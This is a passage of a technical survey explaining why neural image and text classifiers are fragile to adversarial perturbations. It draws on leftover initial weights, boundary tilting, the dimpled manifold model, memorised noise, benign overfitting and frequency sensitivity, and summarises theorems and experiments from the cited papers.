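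To test the effect of initialization, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks with the standard initialization, except that they divided the first layer's initial weights by increasingly large factors. One dataset consisted of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and the other was MNIST projected onto 32 dimensions. After training, they attacked 200 random points with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the loss. They first allowed steps in any direction, then only within the data subspace, and then only perpendicular to it.

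With smaller initial weights, the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks both needed larger perturbations, but the attack within the subspace was almost unaffected. The theory predicts this, because training changes the weights within the subspace but not the others. Smaller initial weights therefore do not reduce any fragility a network has along directions that carry signal.

As in the linear model, weight decay also shrinks the useful weights. He and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a sum of three sine functions, with three informative inputs and two that were always zero. Stronger weight decay made the networks respond less to noise in the two empty inputs, but it raised both training and test loss.

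### Which assumptions matter?

Fixing the output weights is the least important restriction. If gradient descent also trains the $u_i$, the gradient for each $w_i$ is still a multiple of the input, so the leftover weights don't change. The expected squared slope off the subspace becomes $\frac{\ell}{d}\sum u_i^2$, where the sum is over the active neurons. Training that enlarges the output weights therefore also makes the network steeper in empty directions.

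In small experiments, Melamed and colleagues trained every layer of two-layer and five-layer networks on seven points along a line in the plane. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. Dividing the initial weights by 3 moved it further away, and so did weight decay.

For deeper networks, there is an upper bound on how much the leftover weights can affect the output, but no matching lower bound. He and colleagues show that each later layer can amplify a change by at most the norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these norms gives the upper bound. A network with large norms can be fragile, but the bound doesn't prove that training produces such a network. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) also links the initial weights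 to robustness in networks with many layers, but its theorem concerns the whole initial weight matrices, not just the parts along empty directions. The paper reports that longer training improves accuracy on unaltered data but lowers robustness.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a separate weight for every pixel, so the loss never trains the weights for a border pixel that is always black. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the image. The weights that multiply the border pixel also multiply pixels in the middle, so gradient descent trains them. The proof does not cover convolutional networks, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found some that hardly respond to directions without signal.

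Photographs do not lie in a flat subspace. The images in the MNIST experiment did only because projecting them onto 32 dimensions removed all variance along the other 752. CIFAR-10 images vary a little even along their low-variance directions, so the loss does train the weights there, though slowly. For linear networks with several layers, He and colleagues prove that the time gradient descent needs is inversely proportional to the variance off the subspace. In their experiments, ReLU networks needed many more examples than linear ones before the off-subspace response became small.

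Many researchers think of natural images as lying near a curved, low-dimensional surface called a manifold. Curvature undermines the argument about frozen weights. A circle in the plane, for example, is one-dimensional, but its points span both dimensions of the plane, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them and the data influence every first-layer weight. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small perturbations perpendicular to a curved manifold can change the predicted class.

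A theorem by Anders and colleagues, which *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates, applies to any smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it. One can add a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold but has almost any desired gradient perpendicular to it. The outputs on the data therefore do not determine the perpendicular gradient. This shows that fragile functions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. The 2026 paper also notes that the network's architecture and training constrain the perpendicular gradient, and in its experiments on trained networks that gradient was highly informative rather than arbitrary.

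Slow training can also leave a network fragile even when the loss influences the weights. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies a very small network with a standard initialization that sets the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, to zero. These zero biases give the network the best possible margin at the start, but gradient descent first reduces this margin and then restores it extremely slowly.

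### Boundary tilting

The geometric idea is older than these theorems. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) took a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a plane, and tilted the plane towards a direction $z$ along which the data vary little. If the data don't vary along $z$ at all, tilting multiplies every score by the same positive number, so it changes no classification, but it brings the boundary closer to the data.

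Even if the images vary slightly along $z$, the boundary can tilt a long way without changing many classifications. In their example, the standard deviation along $z$ is a thousandth of that along the direction that separates the classes. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, but it cuts their typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth. Tilting it to 89.9 degrees would change about 17% of the classifications, which would be noticeable on an ordinary test set.

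Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilting that improves accuracy from tilting that does not. A classifier may have to put weight on a low-variance direction because it carries signal, and the gain in accuracy then comes with some fragility. Further tilting makes the classifier more fragile without making it more accurate. They attribute this unnecessary tilting to overfitting when regularisation is too weak, whereas Melamed and colleagues trace it to initial weights that training never changes. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

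They also give an example in which inputs without signal do no harm. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks a wide margin, on 5,000 images of each class. It gave the 5,000 noisy pixels weights near zero. Changing its prediction required turning the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

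### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) extend the geometric picture to curved manifolds and deep networks. They propose that during training the decision boundary first moves very close to the image manifold, then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A steep slope perpendicular to the manifold makes this easier because the dimples can then be shallow. An adversarial perturbation only has to cross the nearest dimple, which would explain why it is so small and does not look like the other class.

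Plots of the boundary during training show both phases in two and three dimensions. For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. They compared unrestricted attacks with attacks restricted to directions along or perpendicular to the approximate manifold. Perpendicular attacks needed perturbations only 1 to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, while attacks along the manifold needed perturbations 3.6 to 6.2 times as long.

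A random direction would give similar figures, so these may not be evidence for the model. If the manifold has $k$ of the $n$ dimensions, a random vector is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as its part along the manifold. The table compares this ratio with the measurements, including those for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Perturbation length divided by the length of its part along the manifold | Same ratio for a random vector | Length needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack |
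|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

The perturbations are more perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors only for CIFAR-10, and only slightly. For MNIST they are much less perpendicular than random vectors, which Shamir and colleagues suggest may be because a linear classifier can already classify the digits well. The attack lengths add little independent evidence, because if the classifier is roughly linear near the image, the ratio in the last column has to match the one in the third. The two ratios do nearly match.

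The measurements are compatible with networks being about equally sensitive in all directions, most of which are perpendicular to the manifold because it has so few dimensions. That would be enough to make small perpendicular perturbations effective. The measurements therefore do not show that training makes networks especially sensitive in the perpendicular directions.

The approximation of the manifold is also crude. The CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.9 away from their reconstructions on the approximate manifold, while an unrestricted adversarial perturbation was only about 0.3 long. The directions perpendicular to this manifold may contain signal too, since an autoencoder with 128 dimensions probably discards much of the signal that Prach and Lampert found in the low-variance components of CIFAR-10.

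### Text classifiers and the problem of transfer

In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) applied the theory to text. They represented each film review in the IMDB dataset as 500 words with 64 numbers per word, or 32,000 dimensions. About 6,000 principal components held practically all the variance, leaving about 26,000 directions with almost none.

A common way to explain a classifier's decision is to pick the words with the largest gradients, but a gradient may be large only because of leftover weights. Melamed and Caruana therefore trained several networks from different random starts. They discarded words with very large gradients and, from the rest, chose those whose gradients pointed in similar directions across the networks. For a negative review, the standard method picked neutral words, while theirs picked phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible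 plot". For a malicious computer script, their method picked the commands that turn downloaded content into a program and run it. These are individual examples, so they do not measure how often the method works.

The method relies on a theorem about the two-layer networks of Melamed and colleagues. If two such networks start from separate random weights, their off-subspace gradients at the same input are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of at most about $1/\sqrt\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of empty directions. With 752 empty directions, this bound is about 0.04. A perturbation that exploits the leftover weights of one network should therefore hardly affect the other.

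But adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks with different initial weights, architectures and even training images. Independent random weights cannot explain this, so perturbations that transfer must exploit something the networks share. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main problem their model leaves open, and they hope the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it.

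## How do irrelevant features that vary between images gain weight?

If an irrelevant feature varies between training images, the loss depends on its weight, so training changes that weight. The best value is zero, but in a finite training set the feature correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and training fits this correlation. This weight depends on the training images, so two networks with different initial weights can share it if they learn from the same images. Nuisance directions could therefore account for some of the transfer of adversarial perturbations that random initial weights cannot explain.

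### Features with little variance get the least certain weights

Suppose a linear model has $n$ training examples, and their labels contain noise of variance $\tau^2$. One input feature has mean zero and variance $v$, is independent of the other features and has no influence on the label. Least squares, the method that minimises the squared training error, should give it a weight of zero. Instead it gives it a weight of about

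$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i \xi_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat w) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{n v},$$

where $x_i$ is the feature's value in example $i$ and $\xi_i$ is the noise in that example's label. The variance formula follows because the sum of the squared values is about $nv$. With 10,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 if $v = 1$, but a standard deviation of 1 if $v = 0.0001$. When a feature hardly varies, even a large weight on it changes the predictions very little, so the data say little about what the weight should be.

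For the same reason, the wrong weight does little harm on ordinary inputs. It multiplies a feature of variance $v$, so it adds $v \times \tau^2/(nv) = \tau^2/n$ to the expected squared test error, whatever $v$ is. But it also adds $\tau^2/(nv)$ to the squared norm of the weights, which raises the adversarial risk, as in Ribeiro and Schön's formula.

For example, 100 irrelevant features with variance 0.0001 add only about 0.01 to the test error, but their weights have a norm of about 10. A perturbation of length 0.1 can then move the output by 1 while changing each feature by only about 0.01, which is one standard deviation. Features in ordinary inputs deviate from their means by that much too, but with random signs, so most of the effects on the output cancel, whereas an adversary chooses the signs so that the effects add up.

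A ridge penalty $\lambda$ reduces the variance of the weight to $\tau^2 v/(n(v+\lambda)^2)$. In the example, $\lambda = 0.001$ lowers the standard deviation of each irrelevant weight from 1 to 0.09, but it also shrinks useful weights on features with the same variance by a factor of 11. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect if the weights start at zero, because the weights on low-variance features grow slowly.

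### How a model memorises the noise around a picture

A model may use random details of single images, such as Bombari and Mondelli's noise frames, to fit every label exactly. Their analysis covers models of the form $f(z) = \langle \varphi(z), \theta\rangle$, where $\varphi$ is a fixed function that turns an image into a list of features and $\theta$ is the vector of trainable weights. As in linear regression, gradient descent finds the exact fit whose weights are closest to their initial values.

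Take a training image $z_1$ with label $y_1$, and let $f_{-1}$ be the model that the same training would produce without this image. Bombari and Mondelli use two quantities to work out how much the full model memorises about the image's frame. They call one of them stability, although a large value means that the model is unstable. It is the change in the output that results from adding the image to the training set:

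$$S(z) = f(z) - f_{-1}(z).$$

The full model fits $y_1$ exactly, so $S(z_1) = y_1 - f_{-1}(z_1)$, which is the error on $z_1$ of a model trained without $z_1$. The average square of this error is therefore the ordinary test error.

The other quantity, feature alignment, describes how much of this change carries over to a different input $z$:

$$F(z, z_1) = \frac{\langle \varphi(z), P\varphi(z_1)\rangle}{\|P\varphi(z_1)\|_2^2}, \qquad S(z) = F(z, z_1)\,S(z_1).$$

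Here $P$ keeps only the part of a feature vector perpendicular to the feature vectors of all other training images. Adding $z_1$ changes the weights only along $P\varphi(z_1)$, because that is the smallest change that fits the new label without changing the predictions on the other images.

Now let $z$ be an image with the same noise frame as $z_1$ but a different picture inside. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, the label of $z_1$ is 1, and the model trained without $z_1$ gives it an output of 0.4. To fit the label, training must raise this output by 0.6. If the alignment is 0.3, the output for $z$ also rises, by $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. The frame now points towards the label of a picture that is no longer there. If the alignment is about the same for every image, the covariance between the output for $z$ and the label $y_1$ is at most

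$$F\,\sqrt{R}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y_1)},$$

where $R$ is the test error. A model that generalises perfectly memorises nothing, because it could predict each label correctly before training on that image.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the alignment is close to a positive constant in two simplified kinds of neural network. A random features model has a random first layer and trains only the output weights. A neural tangent kernel (NTK) model approximates a network by a function that is linear in its weights, which is accurate if training changes each weight only slightly. For a two-layer NTK model they find

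$$F = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{l\ge1}\mu_l^2\,\alpha^l}{\sum_{l\ge1}\mu_l^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the input that belongs to the frame. The $\mu_l$ come from the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies, such as ReLU. They are the coefficients of its derivative when one writes the derivative as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree $l$.

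A frame 10 pixels wide around an MNIST digit makes up 66% of the image. If the derivative of the activation function contains only a constant and a term of degree 1, the alignment is $0.66^2 = 0.44$, and if the second term is of degree 7 instead, the alignment is $0.66^8 = 0.04$. Bombari and Mondelli tried both activation functions on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the one with the degree-7 term led to less memorisation, as the formula predicts.

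To measure memorisation, they replaced the picture in each training image with black, left the frame unchanged, and counted how often the model still gave the missing picture's label. With more training images, test accuracy rose and this "spurious accuracy" fell. In experiments on synthetic data, a larger noise component increased memorisation but did not change test accuracy. Spurious accuracy also fell with more data in fully connected networks, a small convolutional network and two ResNets, which are deep convolutional networks. Sharing weights across an image, as convolutional networks do, therefore does not prevent a network from memorising noise.

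Memorisation can also make a shortcut more harmful. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a simple task with a shortcut. Standard training generalises well on this task until each example gets its own random noise. The model can then follow the shortcut and use the noise to fit the examples where the shortcut fails. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, extend their theory to shortcuts in linear regression.

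### Why fitting noisy labels can leave the test error small

If some training labels are wrong, a model that fits them all has to memorise the errors. Researchers call this benign overfitting when it hardly affects the model's predictions on new inputs.

Suppose a linear model has one useful feature with variance 1 and 100,000 irrelevant features, each with variance 0.0001. It is trained on 1,000 examples whose labels contain noise with variance 1. The irrelevant part $z_i$ of each example has a squared length of about $100{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 10$, and the irrelevant parts of different examples are almost perpendicular. To fit the noise $\xi_i$ in one label, the model can add $\xi_i z_i/10$ to its weights on the irrelevant features. This changes the output for that example by about $\xi_i$ and hardly changes the others.

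After the model has done this for all 1,000 examples, the squared norm of the added weights is about 100. On a new input, these weights add only $0.0001 \times 100 = 0.01$ to the squared error, because the new input's irrelevant part is almost perpendicular to all the memorised ones. But their norm is 10, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the output by 1, while a random perturbation of that length typically changes it by about 0.003.

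Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove a general version of this result for the minimum-norm solution. They split the directions of the input into a few with high variance and a long tail with low variance. Overfitting is benign under these conditions:

- The number of high-variance directions is small compared with the number of examples $n$.
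- The variance in the tail is spread over many more than $n$ directions.
- The high-variance directions carry nearly all the signal, and their variance is large enough for the model to learn it.

Let $T$ be the total variance in the tail. If the noise variance $\tau^2$ is also much larger than $T/n$, the standard risk goes to zero as $n$ grows, while the adversarial risk grows without limit for any fixed perturbation size. The expected squared norm of the weights is at least a constant times $n\tau^2/T$. In the example, $T$ is 10, so $n\tau^2/T$ is 100.

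Hao and Zhang show that a ridge penalty does not fully solve the problem if the variances and the true weights also decline slowly enough across directions. Any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded then makes the standard risk many times larger than that of the minimum-norm solution. Both risks could still be small, since the minimum-norm solution's standard risk is close to zero. If the variances or the true weights decline quickly, a model that uses only the most important directions can be both accurate and robust, but one has to know how many directions to keep.

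They prove a similar result for two-layer NTK models, but only when the data has more input dimensions than training examples. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, so the theorem does not apply to it. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes such high-dimensional data.

The amount of noise and the training method also matter. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that linear classifiers trained adversarially with moderate perturbations can overfit and still reach nearly optimal standard and adversarial risk. According to Hao and Zhang, this does not contradict their own result, because the proof assumes little noise.

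### Mislabelled neighbours

Noisy labels can also make a classifier fragile, even without irrelevant directions. A classifier that fits a mislabelled image gets that image wrong, so an adversary can attack any correctly classified image nearby by changing it into the mislabelled one.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that this makes every interpolating classifier fragile if the data form dense clusters that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ that it takes to cover all possible inputs, and let $q$ be the fraction of labels that are flipped at random. If there are at least

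$$\frac{8N}{q}\log(200N)$$

training examples, then with 99% probability every classifier that fits them has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. In other words, an adversary with perturbations of size $\epsilon$ can cause an error on at least a quarter of inputs.

The theorem applies to any type of classifier, but it requires far too much data. If MNIST images could be any combination of pixel values, the number of examples required for $\epsilon = 0.2$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm would have hundreds of digits. No theorem this general can do much better. Paleka and Sanyal show that on a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can fit $1.01^d$ noisy examples and still have almost no adversarial risk. For $d = 3{,}072$, that is about 19 trillion examples. The classifier is wrong only in tiny regions around the mislabelled points, which an adversary can seldom reach.

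Real networks behave much worse than this. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, label noise increased the adversarial error with training sets of ordinary size. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that the kinds of functions networks tend to learn must enlarge the effect of each wrong label. In their example, the data lie on a line in the plane, and the region with the wrong label is T-shaped. Its narrow stem covers the mislabelled point, and its wide bar lies just above the line. Many correctly classified points lie under the bar, so a small step upwards changes their predicted label. The example shows that such functions can be fragile, but not that networks learn them.

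The type of label noise also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, of which about 9% were wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. On both datasets, human errors reduced robustness less than the same number of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images nearby for an adversary to exploit. Theorems about random label noise therefore probably overstate the harm from ordinary labelling mistakes. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, but removing such labels was not enough to make networks robust.

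### Irrelevant weights without label noise

With perfect labels, the minimum-norm solution is never longer than the vector of true weights, so Hao and Zhang consider it robust. But some of its length can be in the wrong directions. Suppose all input directions have the same variance, the true weight vector has length 1, and there are half as many examples as dimensions. On average, the minimum-norm solution has a weight of 0.5 along the true direction and a perpendicular part of length about 0.5. Perturbing an input along this perpendicular part changes the output but not the correct answer.

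Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied perturbations of this kind, which leave the correct answer unchanged. A ridge penalty shrinks both the relevant and irrelevant parts of the solution. The standard risk weights errors in both parts equally and is lowest with no penalty. The adversarial risk weights the irrelevant part more heavily, so with large enough perturbations some penalty is better than none, even without noise. In their experiments on MNIST images of ones and threes, with doubtful examples removed, stopping training early also made networks more robust.

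*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) shows how accurate such a model can be while remaining fragile. In its setup, each input has one signal coordinate with variance $\gamma$ and $d$ nuisance coordinates with variance 1. The learner does not know which direction is the signal. The correct answer is the signal divided by $\sqrt\gamma$, which has variance 1, so a model that always outputs zero has a test error of 1.

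Suppose the learner has a single training example. Its signal is $\sqrt\gamma$, its label is 1, and its nuisance part $v$ has squared length $d$. Gradient descent from zero can only produce a multiple of this example, $w = cx$. The test error is

$$(\gamma c - 1)^2 + d c^2.$$

The first term is the error in the weight on the signal, and the second comes from the weights on the nuisance coordinates. The test error is smallest when $c = \gamma/(\gamma^2 + d)$, where it equals $d/(\gamma^2+d)$. With $\gamma = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$, $c$ is $1/110$ and the test error is about 0.09, so one example is enough for accurate predictions.

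The learned weights still include $cv$, the nuisance part of the training example, which Ranade and Sahai call the nuisance residue. Its length is $\sqrt{1{,}000}/110 = 0.29$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that does not change the signal can therefore change the output by as much as $0.29\epsilon$. This is about 32 times the effect of a random perturbation of the same length, which typically changes the output by $0.29\epsilon/\sqrt{1{,}000} = 0.009\epsilon$.

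The nuisance part of a new input typically has a length of about 32. A perturbation a tenth as long can move the output by 0.91, almost the standard deviation of the correct answer, whereas a random one of the same length typically moves it by only 0.03.

The training example's label is 1, but the model's output for it is 10, with 0.9 coming from the signal and 9.1 from the example's own nuisance part. Fitting the label exactly would require dividing all the weights by 10. The weight on the signal would then be far too small, and the test error would be 0.83.

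Ranade and Sahai interpret the model physically. For these values of $\gamma$ and $d$, it describes 1,001 sensors that measure the same quantity, each with a noise variance of about 10. We don't know how strongly each sensor responds, but we have a reading from each, taken when the quantity was known to be 1. A natural rule is to multiply each new reading by the same sensor's old reading and average the products. For new measurements, the old and new errors are independent, so their products mostly cancel. If we apply the rule to the old readings, each error is multiplied by itself, and the squares add up.

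More training examples help because their nuisance parts point in different directions and partly average out. The table follows from Ranade and Sahai's formulas for $\gamma = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$. It compares the minimum-norm solution, which fits every label, with the weighted sum of the training examples that has the lowest test error. The perturbation is again a tenth as long as a typical nuisance part.

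| Training examples | Best model: test error | Best model: effect of the worst perturbation | Exact fit: test error | Exact fit: effect of the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |

For the best model, the test error falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, but the effect of the worst perturbation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. One example is enough to bring the test error below 0.1, while bringing the effect of the perturbation below 0.1 takes about 100. The exact fit becomes more fragile as it learns to use the signal, and only later becomes more robust.

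The calculation assumes a linear model and training examples whose nuisance parts are exactly perpendicular. The contrast between the two models also depends on the training procedure. A single pass through the data with a large learning rate comes close to the best model, while training until the model fits every label leads to the exact fit, which is less fragile when data are scarce. If two models learn from separate examples, their nuisance residues are almost perpendicular, so this mechanism cannot explain why perturbations transfer between networks trained on different images.

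With noisy labels, more data can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example with 100,000 irrelevant features, going from 1,000 to 2,000 training examples doubles the squared norm of the memorised weights, because the model has twice as many wrong labels to fit. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that more data can also reduce the robustness of interpolating models when the true function is smooth but not linear, and calls this the "curse of sample size". The result applies even to the most robust model that fits the data, so changing the training method cannot avoid the problem as long as the model fits the noisy labels too closely.

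## Do image classifiers respond to frequencies they do not need?

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on high frequencies that they barely need. But those frequencies carry information about the label, so this dependence is not good evidence for leftover initial weights or memorised noise. When researchers removed some frequencies from the training images altogether, the networks became almost insensitive to changes in those frequencies. The theory of zero-variance directions predicts the opposite. The networks in these experiments differ from those in the theory in several ways, which may explain the conflict.

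### Which frequencies carry signal?

Ma and colleagues removed some of the DCT components from the training images of several datasets, trained networks on the filtered images and tested them on the original test images. In one version, they removed the same highest-frequency components from every image. In another, they removed each image's smallest-magnitude components. Both times, they could set more than half of the components to zero with very little loss of accuracy.

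They conclude that natural images contain a lot of information irrelevant to a classifier, but the result only shows that a network can learn the task without these components. The components may still carry signal that the remaining ones also carry, as the low-variance components of CIFAR-10 do. The version that filters each image separately is even weaker evidence about particular frequencies, because a component missing from one image may be present in another.

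A more direct test is to train and test a network on only the frequencies in question. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, did this with ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy. A network given only high frequencies reached about 50%, although people can hardly see anything in such images. A network given only very low frequencies, which leave images looking like blobs of colour, reached just over 30%.

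Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the same for smaller images. A network trained and tested on MNIST digits without the lowest quarter of their frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 57% on images that contained only the highest quarter of the frequencies, compared with 10% for guessing. So the high frequencies of these datasets are irrelevant in the sense of Ma and colleagues, but they still contain signal.

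Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the original images. The networks trained on low frequencies reached 62% to 77% accuracy, depending on the cutoff, while those trained on high frequencies reached at most 20%. The high-frequency networks may have failed because the original images also contain strong low frequencies, which these networks had never encountered, rather than because high frequencies lack signal.

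### Dependence on redundant frequencies

The same kind of mismatch can show how much an ordinary network depends on high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and again on their low-pass version of it, which keeps only the lowest quarter of the frequencies. They then tested the networks on both versions.

| Network | Trained and tested on original images | Trained on original images, tested on low-pass images | Trained on low-pass images, tested on original images |
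|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% | 85.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.5% | 89.7% |

Including the other three quarters of the frequencies in training improves accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, but removing them from the test images lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by 28 to 66 points. The most accurate of the three networks depends on them the most.

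In some cases the high frequencies override the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly in full and when they contained only high frequencies. When the images contained only low frequencies, the network misclassified them, although they looked almost the same as the originals to a person. Wang and colleagues selected these images to illustrate the effect, so we cannot infer from them how common it is.

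They also tested a network that finds objects in larger photographs. On a standard accuracy measure, it scored 35.6% with the original photographs, 27.5% with only the low frequencies and 10.7% with only the high frequencies. The high frequencies therefore helped overall, but in 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs, the network recognised some objects better without them.

A network may use redundant frequencies because they reduce the training loss a little further. Wang and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 during training and found that it learned low-frequency patterns early. After one pass through the training images, it classified about 40% of them correctly from their lowest frequencies alone. They then trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. This network learned almost nothing from the lowest frequencies and took three times as many passes to reach a similar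 training accuracy. This suggests that networks use high frequencies partly to memorise individual images, which would fit the theory of how irrelevant features gain weight.

### Adding noise to one band of frequencies at a time

To measure how networks respond to different frequencies, Ma and colleagues divided the DCT components into ten bands, from the lowest frequencies (band 0) to the highest (band 9). Each band contains the same number of components. They generated random noise $\delta$, kept only the part in band $i$ and turned it back into pixels:

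$$\Delta x^{(i)} = C^\top\big(M^{(i)} \odot \delta\big)\,C.$$

Here $C$ is the matrix of cosines, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the mask $M^{(i)}$ is 1 for components in the band and 0 for all others. Because the bands are equally large, the noise has about the same length in each. They added ten random samples of this noise to every test image and recorded the average drop in accuracy.

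They report results for MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Noise in the lowest band lowered the accuracy of all networks by a similar amount. In higher bands, the effect depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) soon stopped responding to the noise as its frequency rose, while those trained with Adam or RMSProp remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in bands 5 to 7.

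Some networks therefore respond to frequencies they do not need. But a network that responds weakly to random noise can still be fragile. A band of a CIFAR-100 image has about 307 dimensions, so in a linear model the worst perturbation within the band has about $\sqrt{307}$, or 18, times the effect of a random one of the same length. Adversarial perturbations of length 0.3 lowered the SGD-trained networks' accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60% to 6%. Ma and colleagues did not restrict these perturbations to particular bands, so we don't know which frequencies were responsible.

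The gap between the effects of random and adversarial perturbations can be even larger in a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Ma and colleagues took one pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its final part on Imagenette with SGD. Strong random noise across all frequencies lowered its accuracy only from 99% to 91%, while adversarial perturbations of length 0.5 lowered it to 6%, although the noise is about 245 times as long in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional network that they trained from scratch had an accuracy of 50% under the random noise and 71% under the adversarial perturbations. The two networks differ in their training as well as their design, so the comparison does not show that transformers are more fragile.

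Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity more finely by adding a single wave to each image. On CIFAR-10, their waves had norm 4, much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. An ordinary network made many errors for waves of all but the lowest frequencies. This response was stronger than the one Ma and colleagues found with SGD, perhaps because a single wave concentrates the perturbation in one direction.

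Differences between the networks may also matter. Ma and colleagues left out batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Wang and colleagues found that networks with this step make more use of high frequencies, and they suggest that the rescaling makes faint high-frequency signals easier to pick up.

A network's sensitivity to waves also does not always predict its sensitivity to more realistic changes. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same average frequencies as simulated fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

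### Evidence that networks ignore directions without signal

No one knows exactly which directions in photographs carry signal, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues started with synthetic inputs of 100 dimensions, in which only one direction depends on the label. The other 99, the nuisance directions, contain random noise with standard deviation 1. They trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 examples and measured its margins, then did the same for logistic regression, a linear classifier.

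| Model | Median margin along the useful direction | Median margin within the 99 nuisance directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-layer network | 2.50 | 12.36 |
| Logistic regression | 2.49 | 38.3 |

If the network were equally sensitive along all 100 directions, an adversary who could combine the 99 nuisance directions would need a perturbation of length only about 0.25. The adversary actually needs one of length 12.36, which is longer than the entire noise part of a typical input (about 9.9). If we treat the network as linear, its weight on a typical nuisance direction is about a fiftieth of its weight on the useful one.

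The network is therefore nearly insensitive to nuisance directions, but it is about three times as sensitive to them as logistic regression. Even logistic regression has some sensitivity to them, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain with a linear classifier that starts at zero and takes a single training step. Each of the $N$ examples pushes the useful weight in the same direction, so it grows in proportion to $N$. The pushes on a nuisance weight have random signs and mostly cancel, so it grows only in proportion to $\sqrt N$. With 10,000 examples, the useful weight gains a factor of 100 over each nuisance weight, but the nuisance weights are still not zero.

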